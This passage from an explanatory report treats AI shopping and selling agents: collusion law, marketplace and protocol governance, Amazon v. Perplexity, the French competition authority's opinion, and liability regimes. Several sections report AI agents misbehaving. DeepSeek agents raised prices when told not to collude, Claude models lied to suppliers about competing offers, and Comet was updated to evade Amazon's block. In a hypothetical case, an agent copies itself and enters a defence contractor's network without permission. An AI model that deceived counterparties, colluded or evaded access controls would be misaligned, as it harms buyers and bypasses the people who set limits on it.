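One proposal is to widen the meaning of an agreement. The economist Joseph Harrington suggested in 2018 that the law should prohibit pricing algorithms that sustain collusion, whether or not anyone communicated. He argues that courts look for communication because they can't observe a manager's thinking, but investigators can test an algorithm. They could cut a rival's price by $10 and see whether a phone agent responds with a two-week price war before returning to $219. If it does so repeatedly, it is punishing competition. The weakness of this test is that an honest seller might also cut its price sharply and raise it again later, and the same agent may behave differently when given its price history in another form.

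Another option is to presume that sellers are colluding if their prices stay, say, 15% above an estimate of the competitive price, and let them prove otherwise. Deployers have the prompts, costs and logs, so it may be fair to make them explain their prices. But the estimate could easily be wrong, particularly for sellers with better phones. The screen in the previous section flagged 90 markets with cartels and 495 without. If rebutting the presumption cost $10,000 per market, honest sellers would spend nearly $5 million, or $55,000 for each cartel flagged.

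Regulators could instead require firms to build compliance into their agents. The CMA already recommends auditing data, testing how prompts affect behaviour and explicitly instructing agents not to collude. A legal duty would prevent some harm, and regulators could enforce it without proving an agreement. But instructions alone are unreliable, as shown by the DeepSeek agents that charged more when told not to collude. A useful duty would therefore have to require pricing tests like those in the certification proposal, which would place the same burden on small deployers.

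The case for leaving the law unchanged is that matching prices is a normal part of competition, and a seller that can't respond to its rivals' prices can't match their discounts. In the Atlantic City case, the International Center for Law & Economics asked whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas would be breaking the law. The Third Circuit accepted the warning against criminalising shared software, but found that the complaint alleged much more than that. Existing law has also produced large settlements in the RealPage case, and the CMA says researchers have not reached a consensus on algorithmic collusion.

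These arguments are much weaker for agents that make explicit deals than for sellers that never communicate, where they are strongest. For explicit deals, it is unresolved who is responsible. A narrow reform could make deployers liable in civil law for any agreement their agents reach, even if no one read the messages. This would not affect ordinary price-matching. High prices without contact between sellers would remain legal, but other jurisdictions could give their authorities powers like the CMA's to change how such markets work without fining the sellers.

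## Who writes and enforces marketplace rules

Competition law deals with cartels and dominant firms, but private companies write most of the other rules that AI agents trade under. Marketplace operators decide who may enter and whose offers buyers see first. Payment companies and standards bodies design the protocols agents use to order and pay. Developers influence how an agent behaves in every marketplace by training the model it runs on.

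### Rules built into protocols

In the US, an industry body called the x402 Foundation governs one of the main standards for agents' payments, and the federal government had issued no rules of its own by late August 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026). The foundation has 40 members and began operating in July under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Its 16 premier members include Visa, Mastercard, Google, Stripe, Shopify and Amazon's cloud business, but no consumer groups.

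In 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created x402, the protocol mentioned earlier as a way to charge for messages, and later handed it to the foundation. After receiving a server's price, the agent signs a transfer, usually in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. An intermediary confirms the transfer on a blockchain before the server releases what the agent requested. The buyer doesn't need an account, a subscription or a card. Coinbase reported more than 160 million payments by agents on its Base network in June.

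These steps establish that somebody paid, but not who deployed the agent or whether the purchase matched its description, and they include no way to get a refund. Someone has to add identity checks and escrow from other systems. A marketplace that used only x402 would not raise p or S in the deterrence condition.

Protocols can also determine who gets to sell. *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026), an opinion from France's competition authority, compares two protocols for shopping agents. Under Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a shop publishes a file on its own website listing what it offers and how customers can pay. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, a shop must apply to join and then regularly send in its catalogue. Whoever decides on those applications can refuse dishonest sellers, but can also refuse competitors.

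### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, are disputing whether a store can keep out its customers' agents. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

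Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet browser in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It said that Comet entered its store without permission, disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertising, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

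In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop using its Comet assistant to shop on Amazon while the case continued. The order was on hold during the appeal, and the Ninth Circuit overturned it on August 4. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. Amazon's claim relied on a hacking law that applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the court held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence so far, the shopper was the one accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges.

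The ruling is narrow. The court did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and in a footnote it left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. On September 10 the court declined to rehear the case.

Amazon then turned to contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers who used Muse saw a warning that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. The Perplexity case was still going in early November, according to *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026).

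Relying on terms of service moves some of the risk to customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. He warns that people might face legal trouble for visiting a website without first checking its rules. But he accepts that websites need to keep out hostile software, and sees no easy answer.

Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and ignores the personalisation on Amazon's shopping pages. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment details. Amazon has not publicly accused Muse of cheating sellers.

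Amazon's complaint about identification is reasonable, because an operator can't penalise a badly behaved agent that it can't recognise. But Amazon also wants agents to respect a shop's decision to exclude them altogether. A blanket ban rewards disguise, because an agent that identifies itself gets blocked, while one that passes for an ordinary browser may get through. An operator that wants agents to identify themselves honestly has to admit at least some of those that do.

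### Other platforms

Amazon has also blocked agents from Google and OpenAI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, instead gives ChatGPT access to the products that eligible merchants register in its catalogue, and the merchants don't have to do anything else. Walmart and the French supermarket chain Carrefour helped Google develop its shopping protocol, which suggests that they want agents' business on terms they have helped to write. Some shops let agents in but instruct them to read and follow the terms of sale.

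Meta objects to being shut out of Amazon, but in October 2025 it introduced terms that excluded rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in December, and the European Commission ordered it to restore rivals' access in June 2026 while its investigation continued.

Amazon and Meta both have their own AI assistants, so they have a commercial reason to exclude others even if their security concerns are genuine. A useful test is whether a company has published conditions that an outside agent could meet, and whether its own agent has to meet them too. Amazon has argued in court that its shopping agent differs from Perplexity's, according to Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Some differences would justify different rules. For example, a shop's own agent doesn't need to hand a customer's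 password to another company.

### The French competition authority's opinion

The French authority is more concerned about the companies that make agents than about the shops that block them. Its opinion cites a figure from the research firm Sensor Tower that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the worldwide AI agent sector in May 2026. The authority counts ordinary chatbots as agents, so this is not a share of purchases. In France, agents could recommend products but not yet complete a purchase, and less than 5% of shops' traffic came from them. The authority says that share could reach nearly 25% by 2030.

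In May 2026, the authority asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 shopping questions about electronics, household appliances, hotels and transport to see where their recommendations come from. For electronics and appliances, it also asked 200 follow-up questions requesting specific offers and prices from French shops. It recorded which websites each agent used.

ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 306 of the 350 first questions, or 87%, but cited it only twice. It appears to have consulted Reddit for 171 of the 200 follow-up questions, or about 86%. The opinion gives 49%, which is 171 divided by 350, the number of first questions. Gemini relied more on shops and price-comparison sites such as Idealo, which it consulted for 87% of the follow-ups.

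A seller that planted fake praise on Reddit might therefore influence ChatGPT's recommendations without shoppers seeing the source. The experiment did not test this, or whether the recommended products were good. The authority warns that its results are not statistically significant and that the agents may behave differently in the apps consumers use.

The authority worries that agents show only a few offers and don't explain how they chose them. An agent's developer could favour its own services or those of paying partners, which shoppers would find hard to detect. Automatic repeat purchases could make the problem last, because an agent may keep buying the same product without checking for a better one. Many of the companies the authority consulted also fear that a dominant firm could control a technical standard and impose its conditions on everyone else. The authority considers collusion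 between shopping agents a later risk, since agents can't yet negotiate prices in the French market.

It makes six recommendations:

- Regulators should fully enforce existing law before seeking new rules, and should prefer guidelines, which are quicker to introduce. Any new legislation should be at EU level.
- Competition authorities should watch large technology companies' investments in rival agent developers, whether users can choose other agents, and how agents rank what they recommend.
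- Agent developers should have fair access to the cloud marketplaces that distribute AI models.
- Public bodies should help users compare agents, and should run technical tests of their own.
- Companies should let outside agents work with their services, and let users take their data to another agent.
- The standards for agent commerce should be open, with transparent and collaborative governance.

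These recommendations are mostly about access and choice. They would make it easier to leave a bad agent or marketplace, but they don't require an operator to look for fraud.

### Whether operators gain from policing

Many marketplaces charge a percentage of each sale, and a dishonest sale brings in the same fee as an honest one. Suppose the operator takes 5%, or $10 on a $200 phone, and can spend $5 to block the dishonest sale of a phone with a worn battery. If the buyer then buys from an honest seller in the same marketplace, the operator still collects its $10 and loses only the $5 it spent. If the buyer gives up, the operator also loses the fee, for a total loss of $15.

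The benefit is that fewer buyers leave. If each buyer who leaves would have brought in another $100 in fees, preventing the fraud is profitable when more than 5% of cheated buyers would leave, or more than 15% if preventing it also loses the sale. Buyers of worn batteries may well leave at that rate, but buyers of falsely labelled organic cotton won't, because they never find out. Operators therefore have less reason to look for frauds that buyers are less able to detect.

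Percentage fees also give operators a reason to tolerate cartels. If sellers collude to raise the price of a phone from $200 to $219, the fee rises from $10 to $10.95. The operator gains as long as sales fall by less than about 9%. A flat fee of $10 per phone would remove this conflict, since the operator would lose money whenever high prices reduced sales.

Advertising creates a similar conflict. Manchon points out that someone searching Amazon sees sponsored listings mixed in with the other results, while someone who sends an agent gets a short list and can't tell what it left out. A shop that sells advertising loses some advertising income when customers search through agents, even if the agents find them better products. The agent's developer may face the same conflict if it accepts payment for recommendations.

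Operators with their own trading agents have a further reason to enforce rules unevenly. An operator loses more by suspending its own selling agent, which earns it the whole profit on a sale, than by suspending an outside seller, which pays it only a fee. The operator may also describe a competitor's success as misconduct. Moving enforcement to a separate body would help, as long as the operator couldn't cut that body's budget or replace its staff after an unwelcome decision.

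### When rivalry makes rules stricter

Competition between marketplaces can make rules stricter or looser, depending on what buyers can see. Suppose that in a lax marketplace 10% of phones have hidden battery wear that makes them worth $40 less. A buyer there loses an average of $4 per phone. A strict marketplace cuts the rate to 1% and the average loss to 40 cents, but its checks cost honest sellers $1 per trade.

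If buyers know this, they will pay up to $3.60 more for a phone in the strict marketplace. Honest sellers can then cover the cost of the checks and still earn more than in the lax marketplace. As they move to the strict marketplace, the proportion of cheats in the lax one rises, which widens the gap between the two.

If buyers can't tell the marketplaces apart, they pay the same price in both. An honest seller then makes $5 a trade in the lax marketplace and $4 in the strict one, so it has a reason to leave the strict one. With these numbers, buyers have to recognise at least 28% of the difference in quality for strict rules to pay for themselves.

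Shopping agents could help either strict or lax marketplaces. An agent can compare hundreds of marketplaces, but if it compares only prices, it will favour the lax ones. If marketplaces published fraud rates calculated in the same way, agents could add the expected loss from fraud to each price. The rates would have to come from random inspections, because a marketplace that counted only complaints could lower its rate by making it harder to complain.

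The table shows how the effect of competition depends on who bears the loss.

| Who bears the loss | Can they respond by leaving? | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who discover the fraud | Yes | Stricter rules |
| Buyers who never discover it | They have no reason to | Laxer rules |
| Buyers paying a cartel's price | Only if another marketplace is cheaper | Stricter rules, unless the cartel covers every marketplace |
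| Honest sellers banned by mistake | Yes, if other marketplaces accept them | Fewer mistaken bans, but possibly more fraud |
| People outside the marketplace, such as those who receive spam | No | Laxer rules |

Strict marketplaces also drive some cheating sellers to other ones. Marketplaces could share a list of banned sellers, which would make each ban a harsher penalty. But a mistaken ban would then shut an honest seller out of every marketplace that used the list, and large operators could use it to keep out sellers they disliked for other reasons.

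### What developers teach agents about negotiating

Developers' rules have an advantage over operators' rules because a model that will not lie stays honest even where nobody is checking, so the deterrence condition matters much less. The concentration that worries the French authority could help, because a few companies' training decisions affect a large share of the agents people use.

*Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, October 2026) reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how an agent should negotiate before sending its own agents to do so. The company wanted to know how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side.

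Lawyers are a useful comparison because they owe loyalty to one side but still have duties to the other. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact to others while representing a client. Under the official commentary, statements about how much a client values something, or would accept as a settlement, ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. An agent following the same rule could offer $170 for a phone and call that a fair price even if its user would pay $230, but it could not invent a $170 offer from another seller. Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar false claim when it told a supplier that it was already paying $1.00 for soda.

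This rule matches the earlier distinction between hard bargaining and ruthlessness, but it leaves open how far an agent should press an advantage gained honestly. In Anthropic's own market experiment, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse deals without noticing. An agent on a stronger model could hold back when it recognised a weaker opponent, but its user might reasonably ask why they should pay for the other side's benefit. Refusing to exploit an obvious mistake, such as a laptop listed at $20 instead of $200, would cost users little over time if other agents did the same for them.

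Selection pressure works against any norm that costs deployers money. If honest negotiation earns a shop $5 less per phone, the shop can switch to a less scrupulous model, including an open one it has retrained. The honest model's developer could offset some of the loss if other agents could verify which model they were dealing with and trusted it more, because those agents would need fewer checks and might agree to deals sooner. Few schemes currently identify an agent's model (see the identity section).

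Training can also teach a model one norm but not another. In Andon Labs' tests, Opus 5.5 rejected every chance to collude but still lied to suppliers. Marketplaces would therefore need their own rules even if every developer adopted the lawyers' standard.

### Public checks on private rules

An operator that bans a seller usually investigates the matter and decides it while also controlling a competitor's access to the marketplace, so there is a case for requiring a fair procedure. The seller should at least learn which rule it broke, see the main evidence and be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account for breaking their terms. It is less clear how such rights help a company like Perplexity, whose software arrives through its customers' accounts. One online retailer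 asked the French authority for a similar right against agents, so that shops could understand their ranking and perhaps contest it.

An appeal costs much less than a mistaken ban. In the running example, a ban costs an honest seller $5,000 if it would otherwise have made 1,000 more trades. If a review costs $50, reviewing every ban is worthwhile when more than one review in 100 corrects a mistake. But the operator pays for the review and gains little from it, because buyers will mostly find another seller. The operator will therefore probably offer too few appeals unless the law requires them or sellers pay a deposit that is refunded if they win.

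Dishonest sellers will appeal too, partly to keep trading in the meantime. The operator could let a seller keep trading during the appeal but hold its payments in escrow. This protects buyers from non-delivery and from defects that appear quickly. When the suspected harm is more serious, as with dangerous batteries, the operator should suspend the seller first and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

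Auditors could check whether an operator applies its rules evenly. The French experiment shows that outsiders can learn little, because the authority could record which sites an agent consulted but couldn't see why it chose one product over another. Auditors with access to an operator's records could compare the penalties for the operator's own agents with those for outside agents for the same conduct. They could also change the name of a product's seller and see whether the product's ranking changed.

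This is safer than publishing every detail of the detection system, since a seller that knows the complaint threshold can try to stay just below it. But auditors would see confidential prices and private messages, so they would need strict limits on what they could keep or share. Someone other than the operator would also need to choose and pay them.

Regulators can override private rules, but slowly compared with how fast an agent market can change. The European Commission opened its WhatsApp case in December 2025 and ordered temporary measures six months later. The French authority cites this as evidence that existing law can work in a relatively short time. In the first section's illustration, however, ruthless agents grew from 1% to about 11% of the market in the same length of time.

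Interoperability would reduce the need for such intervention by making it easier to leave. A seller that could take its verified record to another marketplace would have less to fear from an unfair operator, and a shopper could change agents without explaining every preference again. The record would have to include proven fraud as well as praise, or a banned seller could carry only its good ratings to the next marketplace.

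Openness can also make enforcement harder, because a fraudster can keep returning under new identities if a protocol lets any agent use it without an account. The French authority asks for as much openness as security and reliability allow, which leaves room for entry conditions such as verified identity or a bond. Regulators would then have to check that these conditions are no stricter than the risk requires and that the operator's own agents also meet them.

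## Liability for what an agent does

A marketplace can ban a dishonest seller without returning any money to the people it cheated. Liability law lets those people sue for their losses, which also changes the kind of agent a deployer wants. Suppose one selling agent never lies, while another lies in 20% of its trades and gains an extra $15 each time, for an average of $3 more per trade. If the deployer has to repay every overcharge, this advantage disappears, and legal costs make the honest agent the better choice. But if buyers recover only one overcharge in ten, the lying agent still earns $2.70 more per trade.

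Damages also grow with the harm, unlike a fixed bond. A seller that gains $15 by hiding that a battery is dangerous may have to pay for a burnt house.

### Three rules for one false quote

Suppose a selling agent falsely tells a buyer that somebody else has offered $214 for a phone. The buyer pays $215 but could have had the phone for $200. The deployer had told the agent to be honest and didn't know about the lie.

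Under a negligence rule, the deployer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the loss. Care can be judged by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. If checking claimed offers costs 50 cents a trade and prevents an average of $3 in overcharges, a careful deployer would do it. But a deployer that runs the check owes nothing for the lies that get through, so it can keep using a model that sometimes lies and keep the profit from those lies.

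Negligence can also be hard to prove. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that the harm must be foreseeable, which is difficult to show when an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. It expects this obstacle to shrink as the risks become better known. Andon Labs has published several cases of models lying to suppliers about competing prices, so a deployer that gives such a model a sales target can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen an invented offer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that AI systems can be too complex for a victim to show who made a mistake, even when somebody probably did, and considers strict liability a workable alternative.

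Under strict liability, the deployer pays for any loss its agent's false statements cause, no matter how careful the deployer was. The deployer therefore has a reason to switch to a more honest model even if no court would find it careless to use the current one.

Vicarious liability makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the US exception for employees who act independently and not for any purpose of the employer. If the same rule applied to deployers of AI agents, the exception would not cover an agent that invented an offer, even if the deployer had forbidden lying, because the invented offer raises the deployer's revenue.

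| What happened | Negligence | Strict liability | Employer-style rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invented the offer, and the deployer had never tested it | Deployer pays | Deployer pays | Deployer pays |
| The agent invented the offer despite careful testing | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |
| The agent passed on another buyer's fake offer after reasonable checks | Does not pay | Pays | Probably does not pay |

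The employer-style rule fits this case best. Under it, a deployer can't keep the profit from an agent's lie just by showing that it tested the agent, but it doesn't have to pay for every honest mistake. Fraud normally requires someone to know that a statement is false, which is difficult to apply when an agent made the statement. A court could instead ask whether a human salesperson with the same information would have been liable.

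### Who can prevent the lie most cheaply

The buyer might sue the deployer, the developer or the marketplace operator. Economists generally want liability to fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The deployer chooses the model and writes its instructions, the developer can retrain every copy at once, and the operator knows which offers buyers have made in its marketplace.

Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same model and each spends $100 on testing, for a total of $100,000. The developer might achieve as much with $20,000 of extra training. The marketplace operator might spend $5,000 on a check that blocks any claimed offer missing from its records, but this would not catch an invented offer attributed to another marketplace. With these made-up figures, the operator should handle claimed offers inside the marketplace and the developer should handle the rest.

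But the deployer receives the $15, so if only the operator had to pay, the deployer would still prefer the lying agent. It therefore makes sense to let the buyer claim from the deployer, and to let the deployer recover some of the money from a developer or operator that failed to take a cheap precaution.

Contracts can shift the cost further. If a deployer expects to pay $1.50 a trade in damages and the developer can prevent the lies for 20 cents, both would gain if the developer promised to cover all damages in return for an extra 50 cents. But a small deployer usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, which may limit what the developer owes. PYMNTS warns that a company whose agent breaks competition law could face a separate dispute with its AI supplier over who should have prevented it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for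 businesses that use automated systems to make contracts, but the European Law Institute has not yet adopted them.

### The law in late 2026

An agreement between two agents can be a binding contract. Every US state but one has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which covers "electronic agents", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. The phone buyer therefore can't cancel merely because software agreed to the $215, but might be able to cancel because of the false statement.

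It is less clear when a person's earlier instructions amount to consent to particular terms. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* considers this question more useful than whether an AI can form a contract at all. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026) notes that a company may also bind itself by accepting its agent's deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. A deployer could become liable this way if it discovers the invented offer and keeps the extra $15.

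The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement comes from a small-claims case in Canada. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline later refused a partial refund.

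In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected that argument. Moffatt received the difference between the fares paid and the reduced fares, C$650.88, plus interest and fees. By the same measure, the phone buyer's damages would be $15.

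The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because its chatbot contradicted the page it linked to, even though the tribunal had no information about how the airline had built or tested the chatbot. Applied this way, negligence comes close to strict liability. But the decision does not bind other courts, and when a selling agent invents an offer, there may be no page that contradicts it.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which is more accurate than the "simple but powerful guardrail" described by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell (2025), who wrote the law. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault, and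 the buyer still has to prove negligence or find another basis for the claim.

The European Union's revised product liability law does little to help buyers who overpay. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is due to apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It lets people claim for defective products without proving negligence, and it counts software as a product. But it covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so the buyer could not use it to recover the $15. If the phone's battery burned down the buyer's home, the buyer could claim from the manufacturer, or from the refurbisher if it had substantially modified the phone.

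Some of the directive's other rules would be useful in cases about dishonest agents. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, if the claimant shows that the presumed defect or link is likely. A contract can't take away an injured person's rights. An online marketplace can be liable if consumers would reasonably think it was the seller and it fails to identify a responsible company within a month.

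UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's trade law commission, has published a model law on automated contracting for governments to adopt. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes an agent's actions to the person who uses the agent for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. It makes an exception for obvious errors. If a seller's agent accepts $2 for a $200 phone, the buyer can't hold the seller to that price if the seller couldn't reasonably have expected this and the buyer should have known that. The model law leaves the question of who pays damages to other law.

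UNCITRAL's (2026) table of national enactments, updated in September, does not include the model law. In a note in May, UNCITRAL (2026) called the uptake of its electronic commerce texts "uneven" and outlined a plan to combine them, including the model law, into one.

### When the deployer cannot pay

Suppose a lie gains a deployer $15 and has a 10% chance of being proven in court (p = 0.1). If courts award $150 for every proven lie, the expected penalty is $15, which cancels the gain. But a deployer with only $60 in assets can lose at most $60, so its expected penalty is only $6. Raising the award to $1,500 makes no difference. Such a deployer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages it owes and so they don't deter it.

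The formal analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Running many agents makes the problem worse, because a deployer with $60 to lose has the same $60 at stake whether it cheats one buyer or forty. A richer deployer can also make itself judgment-proof by running each agent through a separate company and withdrawing the profits every day.

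Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a seller has a 10% chance of accidentally shipping a phone with a dangerous battery, which would cause $150 of damage. An inspection that costs the deployer $5 in time cuts the chance to 4%. It prevents an average of $9 in damage, so it is worth doing. Under strict liability, a deployer who has only $60 expects to pay $6 without the inspection and $2.40 with it, so it skips the inspection because spending $5 would save it only $3.60. Under negligence, the deployer isn't liable if it inspects the phone, so it does the inspection because spending $5 saves it the full $6.

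This advantage doesn't extend to profitable lies. The deployer would lose $15 in profit by preventing the invented offer, but it risks only $6 under either rule by allowing it.

### Insurance, minimum assets and other people's money

Poor deployers have little reason to insure themselves. If an agent always lies, $150 of cover would cost its deployer a fair premium of $15 a trade, to avoid an expected loss of only $6. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for damages that the person could not have paid anyway.

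If insurance is compulsory and the insurer knows which agents lie, a liar's $15 premium cancels the gain from lying, while an honest seller pays almost nothing. If the insurer can't tell which ones lie and a fifth of sellers always do, it has to charge everyone $3. Lying then still earns $15 more than honesty, and honest sellers lose $3 of their $5 profit. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful the insured are, and may weaken it when they can't.

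Insurers could observe an agent more closely than they can observe a driver. They could read its logs, compare its statements with marketplace records and replay past negotiations. As with certification, the deployer might change the model after the inspection, so insurers would have to make cover conditional on the deployer reporting such changes.

*The Agent Economy* proposes insurance for every agent, with premiums based on its reputation, safety certificates and record. The insurer would pay the victim and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI errors, and the US start-up AIUC launched a certification standard for agents together with insurance. It is unclear whether premiums are lower for agents that deceive less. Liability policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud, and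 an insurer might argue that the exclusion applies to an invented offer.

A minimum asset requirement is simpler. A deployer that must own at least $150 can pay the whole award. Unlike money posted as a bond, this money stays in the business, but the deployer can spend or hide it before a court rules.

Such a requirement shuts out poor sellers, honest or not. Suppose it excludes 100 sellers, 20 of whom would have cheated. For each trade they would have made, buyers avoid $300 in overcharges and honest sellers lose $400 in profit. Shavell shows that the best requirement is lower than the full harm, because participants with assets slightly below that amount still have nearly the right incentives and some are worth admitting. Compulsory insurance has a similar drawback, since some people whose activity is worthwhile can't afford the premium.

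Another option is to make the operator pay what the deployer can't. If a court awards $150 and the deployer has $60, the operator pays the other $90, or an average of $9 per dishonest trade. The deployer still loses an average of only $6 per dishonest trade, so the rule works only if it leads the operator to demand a bond, check claimed offers or turn the seller away. Operators may turn away too many small sellers, because they bear the risk while buyers get much of the benefit.

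Developer liability creates a stronger incentive to train models well than deployer liability does. If a model handles a million trades a day and overcharges buyers by $15 in 1% of them, buyers lose $150,000 a day. A deployer with ten of those trades a day accounts for only $1.50 of that on average and may not bother to look for the cause. But a developer shouldn't have to pay when a deployer tells the agent to lie, and a developer of free models may have no more money for damages than the deployer.

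Courts could also scale up damages to make up for rare detection, as in the example of a $150 award for a $15 lie. This works against deployers that can pay, but it leaves more of them judgment-proof. A deployer with $100 can pay $15 in full but not $150. Courts would have to estimate p, the probability of detection, to set the award.

### Losses that never reach a court

Most people won't sue over $15. Moffatt's tribunal fees came to C$125, although the airline had to reimburse them. A class action could combine 10,000 overcharges into a $150,000 claim, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects such cases over errors that agents repeat across thousands or millions of transactions. The claims would be harder to combine if an agent invented a different story for each buyer, and a marketplace's terms may require individual arbitration. An operator with complete records could find the false offers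 itself and refund the buyers automatically, so that they wouldn't need to sue.

Causation is hard to establish when many agents contribute to a decision. The buyer's agent might ask a price-checking agent, which asks three others, one of which repeats the invented offer. Arbel and colleagues describe an imaginary case where a user asks Claude to improve a home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and together they connect to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist. Users who fear liability also have a reason to make their agents hard to trace, so Arbel and colleagues want every agent's actions tied to an identifiable person.

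*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts can assign fault when they can reconstruct how a person and an AI system planned a task together. It concludes that strict liability compensates victims better when the evidence needed for that reconstruction is genuinely unavailable.

If deployers are liable regardless of what they knew, they have less reason to leave their agents' messages unread, but they could still delete the messages so that a buyer can't prove an agent lied. Courts can respond by assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. The tribunal did this in Moffatt v. Air Canada when the airline produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been.

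Strict liability can also discourage useful agents. Suppose an honest agent makes innocent mistakes in 2% of trades, each costing a buyer $15. If buyers prove all of them, strict liability costs the deployer an average of 30 cents a trade. With tenfold damages, the cost is $3, most of its $5 profit. Innocent mistakes may also be easier to prove than lies, since nobody tries to hide them. It would be better to award ordinary damages for mistakes and reserve scaled damages for invented facts. *The Agent Economy* raises the concern that fully liable deployers will control their agents so tightly that the agents become less useful, though buyers may need some extra control over selling agents.

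### Making the agent itself liable

AI agents can't owe damages today because they are not legal persons, as The Fashion Law's *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?* explains. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run and people would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A secure digital certificate would show which actions the company had authorised.

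Their best argument is that deployers can't foresee or monitor everything an agent does without losing the benefit of delegating. They compare the agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. Suing Wal-Mart may be justified if it could have prevented the crime, but the law also needs to punish the employee, who knew the plan and could easily have stopped. An A-corp's agents would need its money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid damages. An A-corp that kept paying damages would eventually run out of both. Damages would directly counteract selection pressure by using up money that would otherwise pay for more copies.

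The main objection is that an A-corp could shield its owner. Suppose the owner puts in $60 and withdraws the profits every day. At p = 0.1, a lying agent lasts ten trades on average and makes $200. After losing the $60, the owner is $140 ahead, while ten honest trades would have made $50. The owner can then start another A-corp the next day. Law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that companies run by algorithms would be useful mostly for crime and might move to the countries with the weakest rules.

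Arbel and colleagues reply that regulators could control access to US markets and computing power, and that owners would remain responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The second point is a negligence rule, so victims would again have to prove what an owner could have done. Requiring each A-corp to hold $150 or carry insurance would help more, but a legislature could impose the same requirement on deployers without making their agents legal persons.
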